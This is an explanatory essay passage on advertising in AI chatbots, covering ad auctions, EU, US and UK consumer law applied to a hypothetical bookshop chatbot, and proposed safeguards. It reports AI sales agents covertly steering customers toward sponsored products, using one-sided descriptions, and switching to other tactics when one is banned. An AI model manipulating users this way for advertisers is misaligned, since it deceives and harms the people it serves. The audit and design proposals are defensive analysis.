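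By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so the ads earned less than a dollar per user per year. That average includes subscribers who see no ads and countries where the ads had barely started. Even so, it is low enough to give OpenAI a reason to show more ads or make each one more effective.

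Conversations are valuable to advertisers because of what people reveal in them. Someone who might type only "travel camera" into a search engine may add in a chat that their hands shake, they leave on Friday and they can't spend more than $400. OpenAI tells advertisers that users explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". Google says that queries in AI Mode are on average three times as long as ordinary searches.

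To choose among the ads, OpenAI uses what OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The page doesn't give the formula, but in the standard version each ad gets the score

score = bid × relevance

and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a camera shop bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a phone company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6. The shop wins by 3.6 to 3.0 and pays 3.0 ÷ 0.9, or $3.33. The weighting keeps a rich advertiser from filling every chat with irrelevant ads. It doesn't check whether the camera is any good, and a poor camera can be highly relevant to a conversation about cameras.

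Advertising helps some users by paying for a free service that many people could not otherwise afford, and OpenAI gives this as its main reason for having ads. *Monetizing Intelligence*, a 2026 economic model of the choice between ads and subscriptions, supports part of this argument. In the model, ads can bring useful service to more people, but they can also leave others worse off, including subscribers who never see an ad. Mid-range plans are lower quality than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions, because ads reduce what people are willing to pay for a better model.

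The same paper notes that the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen sharply. This reduces the pressure to sell ads but doesn't remove the incentive, because a better assistant can make its advertising more valuable.

### A paid recommendation under EU law

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot offers a customer five novels, and a publisher has paid the shop to promote one of them. The chatbot calls that novel gripping and popular with readers, and gives each of the others one flat line, such as "a story about a family in Norway". Every statement is accurate, but whether this is legal depends on where the customer lives and whether the shop discloses the payment.

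Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that meet four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

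A regulator could argue that the bookshop meets the first three conditions. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a sales pitch like this changed many people's choices. But someone who buys an unsuitable novel loses a few dollars and perhaps a few hours, which is hard to call significant harm. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might add up many small losses, but a case about pensions or a child's companion chatbot would be much stronger. The Act's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

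Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The bookshop can meet this duty by calling its assistant an AI assistant, without mentioning the publisher.

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the example better. Its test is whether a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. A trader breaks the rules by hiding important information or by failing to disclose a commercial purpose that isn't clear from context. An amendment that took effect in 2022 bans showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever the technology, so it could well cover a chatbot that searches a catalogue.

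The shop is probably breaking EU law if it hides the publisher's payment, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it labels the book "Sponsored". Under the directive, accurate statements can still be misleading if the overall presentation deceives people. A regulator would have to show that the flat descriptions gave customers a false idea of the other books, for instance by leaving out that they were just as popular.

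In a 2024 case about an Italian lender, Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law's hypothetical average consumer is reasonably well informed and careful, but can still have cognitive biases. That makes it easier to argue that a one-sided comparison could mislead a careful shopper. The court also declined to treat the lender's practice of offering loans and unrelated insurance together as unfair in every case.

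The ban on undisclosed paid rankings doesn't apply if a shop ranks a novel higher because the novel earns the shop more and no publisher has paid. The directive requires marketplaces to explain the main factors behind their rankings, but only when customers can search products from different sellers.

The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation online, but it is not yet law and so does not protect the bookshop's customers. The Commission's programme for 2026 scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year, after which the European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text.

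### American and British law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls a practice deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. Hiding a payment for praise probably meets this test. The FTC's guidance has long required endorsers to disclose payments that the audience wouldn't expect.

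With a clear label, the bookshop would probably avoid a finding of deception. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so selective truths can be deceptive, but the FTC would need to identify the false belief that customers took away. "This is the best of the five" is an opinion, and the assistant may never have said it.

The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial. This test suits chatbots better than the AI Act's test of significant harm, but the shop could reply that customers were free to look up the other books.

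The FTC's chatbot cases so far offer little guidance on paid recommendations. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, a seller of automated sales agents, over claims about how much money its business customers would make. The next month it ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from them. Neither action was about paid product recommendations. Operators can still be held responsible for their chatbots' errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about fares.

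Several American states have rules specifically for bots. A California law that took effect in July 2019 forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers that they are talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person might think it was human. Neither law applies to a bookshop chatbot that tells customers it is an AI.

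Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots goes further. These chatbots may not advertise a product in conversation without clearly labelling the ad and disclosing any business relationship behind it. With narrow exceptions, their operators also may not use what people say to decide which ads to show them. This second rule removes what makes conversations attractive to advertisers, but only for mental health chatbots.

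In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced rules based on the EU directive and kept much the same tests. It bans misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices that would probably change the average consumer's decision. The biggest change is that, since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

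| Rule | Hidden payment | Payment clearly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Unlikely to apply, because the harm is small | Unlikely to apply |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose an AI | Satisfied if customers know it is an AI | Same |
| EU unfair-practices law | Probably broken | Broken only if the overall presentation misleads |
| FTC deception standard | Probably broken | Broken only if customers take away a false belief |
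| UK consumer law | Probably broken | Broken only if the overall presentation misleads |
| California and Maine bot laws | Satisfied if customers know it is an AI | Same |

The law deals fairly well with the secret payment but poorly with the flat descriptions. This gap matters because labels did little to weaken the sales pitch in the bookshop experiment. Five changes to the agents could cover some of what the law leaves out.

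### Keeping advice apart from advertising

An operator can have one model write the answer and another system choose the ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and finds possible ads, and a language model nominates candidates. An auction sets the placement and price. Other checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or arrive too late to display, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction. The result appears below the answer, and information from the ad system isn't meant to flow back into the conversation.

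The bookshop experiment is good evidence for this design. Most of the steering came from the instruction to persuade, so keeping the sponsor out of the text would have prevented it.

Some researchers have proposed the opposite. In one family of designs that Qiu and Mei review, advertisers bid for influence over the wording of the answer. Each advertiser has its own probabilities for the next word, and the system blends them. The simplest blend weights each advertiser by its bid:

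P(word) = (b₁P₁(word) + b₂P₂(word)) ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

If an airline bids twice as much as a hotel, its preferences count twice as much in choosing each word. The finished answer would have no separate sentence to label as an ad. Qiu and Mei found no documented product that works this way.

A chatbot's answers may still serve advertisers even when separate software handles the ads. The Center for Humane Technology (2025) warns that a model whose training rewards advertising income could learn ways of influencing people that nobody designed. It gives the example of a young woman who asks how to impress at a job interview and gets advice about clothes, because fashion retailers spend more on ads than career counsellors do. The answer contains no ad, but it makes her more likely to click the ad below it. To rule this out, a company would have to keep ad clicks and revenue out of the data it uses to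 train and choose the answering model.

Operators can object that separating promotions from recommendations rules out the most effective kind of advertising. Separation is even harder for a shop, because its assistant's whole purpose is to sell. The shop could still have one model rank products by the customer's needs and show any promotions separately.

### Inspecting prompts and logs

An outside auditor would see the assistant's system prompt, what its training rewarded, which products were sponsored, and a sample of its conversations. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs.

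Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities, which for the bookshop would be

influence = P(recommends the book, with the sponsor's instruction) − P(recommends it, without the instruction)

An inspector could measure this by sending the same requests to both versions of the assistant. For a difference of d between the two rates, with p as their average, the number of conversations needed with each version is roughly

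n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If p is 0.5, the test needs about 44 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points at the usual significance level, and about 4,400 to detect a difference of 3 points. Software can play the customer, so even the larger test is practical, but only the operator can supply the version without the instruction.

Reading only the prompt would miss a good deal of manipulation. Zinke-Wehlmann cites a study in which language models designed websites from neutral instructions, and every site had at least one deceptive feature, such as a hidden opt-out. The same review describes a benchmark that tests chatbots for several manipulative behaviours, including favouring their own maker's brand. But most detection tools examine fixed screens or web pages and can't follow a changing conversation.

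Outsiders currently see little of how ChatGPT chooses its ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes early research on who sees them. Even advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match ads to chats, and *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no plans to show them. Withholding the queries protects users' privacy. Privacy is also the best reason not to let inspectors read logs, though they could avoid much of the problem by using test accounts. Companies will also want to keep their prompts and training methods from competitors, so they may accept a regulator bound to secrecy more readily than a public report.

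### Banning particular tactics

An operator can forbid certain tactics in the system prompt and have a second program check each reply before the customer sees it. The easiest tactics to ban are those that are almost never honest, such as inventing a deadline, claiming to have a friend who loved the film, or blaming the user for a child's hunger. EU law already lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is about to end.

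One-sidedness is harder to ban, because a rule against criticising rival products would also stop the assistant from giving useful warnings, for example that a novel is slow. A better rule would require the same kinds of information about every book, such as its subject, its rating and one reason a reader might dislike it. The software could check that the descriptions include this information before showing them.

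The covert version of the bookshop gives a rough idea of how much such a rule might achieve. Its models had to keep the descriptions similar in length. They sold far fewer sponsored books than the open sales pitch, but still about twice as many as chance would produce. A model with a sales goal can switch to another tactic when one is unavailable, so a ban works best if the operator also removes the goal.

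Operators will object, with some justification, that the boundaries are vague. The researchers who labelled the charity conversations found that their own categories overlapped. An assistant prevented from saying anything emotional would be of little use for choosing a novel, since people often want to know whether a book is sad.

### Treating a refusal as final

Under this rule, once a customer clearly declines, the agent may answer questions but may not bring up the purchase again in that conversation unless the customer does. If the customer's reason is based on a mistake, such as thinking the camera has no zoom, the agent may correct the mistake once. It may not respond to "I can't afford it" with a different appeal.

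Much of the technology for a sales chatbot that stops at the first clear no exists. Manzoor and colleagues' model could identify when to end a sales call, and Yoshino and colleagues' robot estimated how firmly people were refusing. De Freitas and colleagues' results with companion apps suggest that operators that respect a refusal may also keep more customers. None of these studies tested such a chatbot.

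An operator can fairly object that some people who refuse would be glad to have heard more. Ross, the stranded van driver, refused to leave until somebody offered his passengers transport. The rule would have allowed that offer because it addressed his reason for refusing. The operator would lose the sales it makes by wearing people down, which the rule is meant to prevent.

Advertising in general assistants already has a weak version of this. ChatGPT users can dismiss an ad. OpenAI reported in March that few did and found this encouraging, but people also ignore ads without dismissing them.

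### Rewarding satisfaction after the sale

An operator could ask customers a month after the conversation whether they are happy with their decision, and train the agent on their answers instead of on sales. It would also have to ask people who bought nothing. If answers were scored from 0 to 1, the agent would receive 1 for a customer who was glad to have left without a camera and 0 for one who regretted buying, whereas in the camera agent's reward a sale could offset a customer's dissatisfaction.

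The delay matters because investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment who had just been steered to the worse fund were almost as satisfied with the advice as those steered to the better one. After a month, a buyer has at least used the camera or read the book. But a saver may never find out that an identical fund charged less, so for financial products the operator would need to compare costs as well as ask about satisfaction.

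This limit has the least evidence behind it. The sales agents studied so far learned from purchases, profits, simulated customers or immediate ratings, and none learned from what customers thought weeks later.

Operators would also have to wait for the data, and most customers ignore surveys. If training needed 10,000 answers and 5% of customers replied, the operator would have to contact 200,000 people. A business the size of Javo's could do that, but a small shop could not. Returns and repeat purchases would give more data, but customers also return shirts that don't fit and may go back to a shop out of habit.

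Advertisers mostly pay for quick results. In most ChatGPT campaigns, they now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase, according to OpenAI. A platform could also make the auction account for buyers' later satisfaction by lowering the relevance score of products they regret. In the earlier example, the camera shop bid $4 and had a relevance of 0.9. If its relevance fell to 0.7, the same bid would score 2.8 and lose to the phone company's 3.0.
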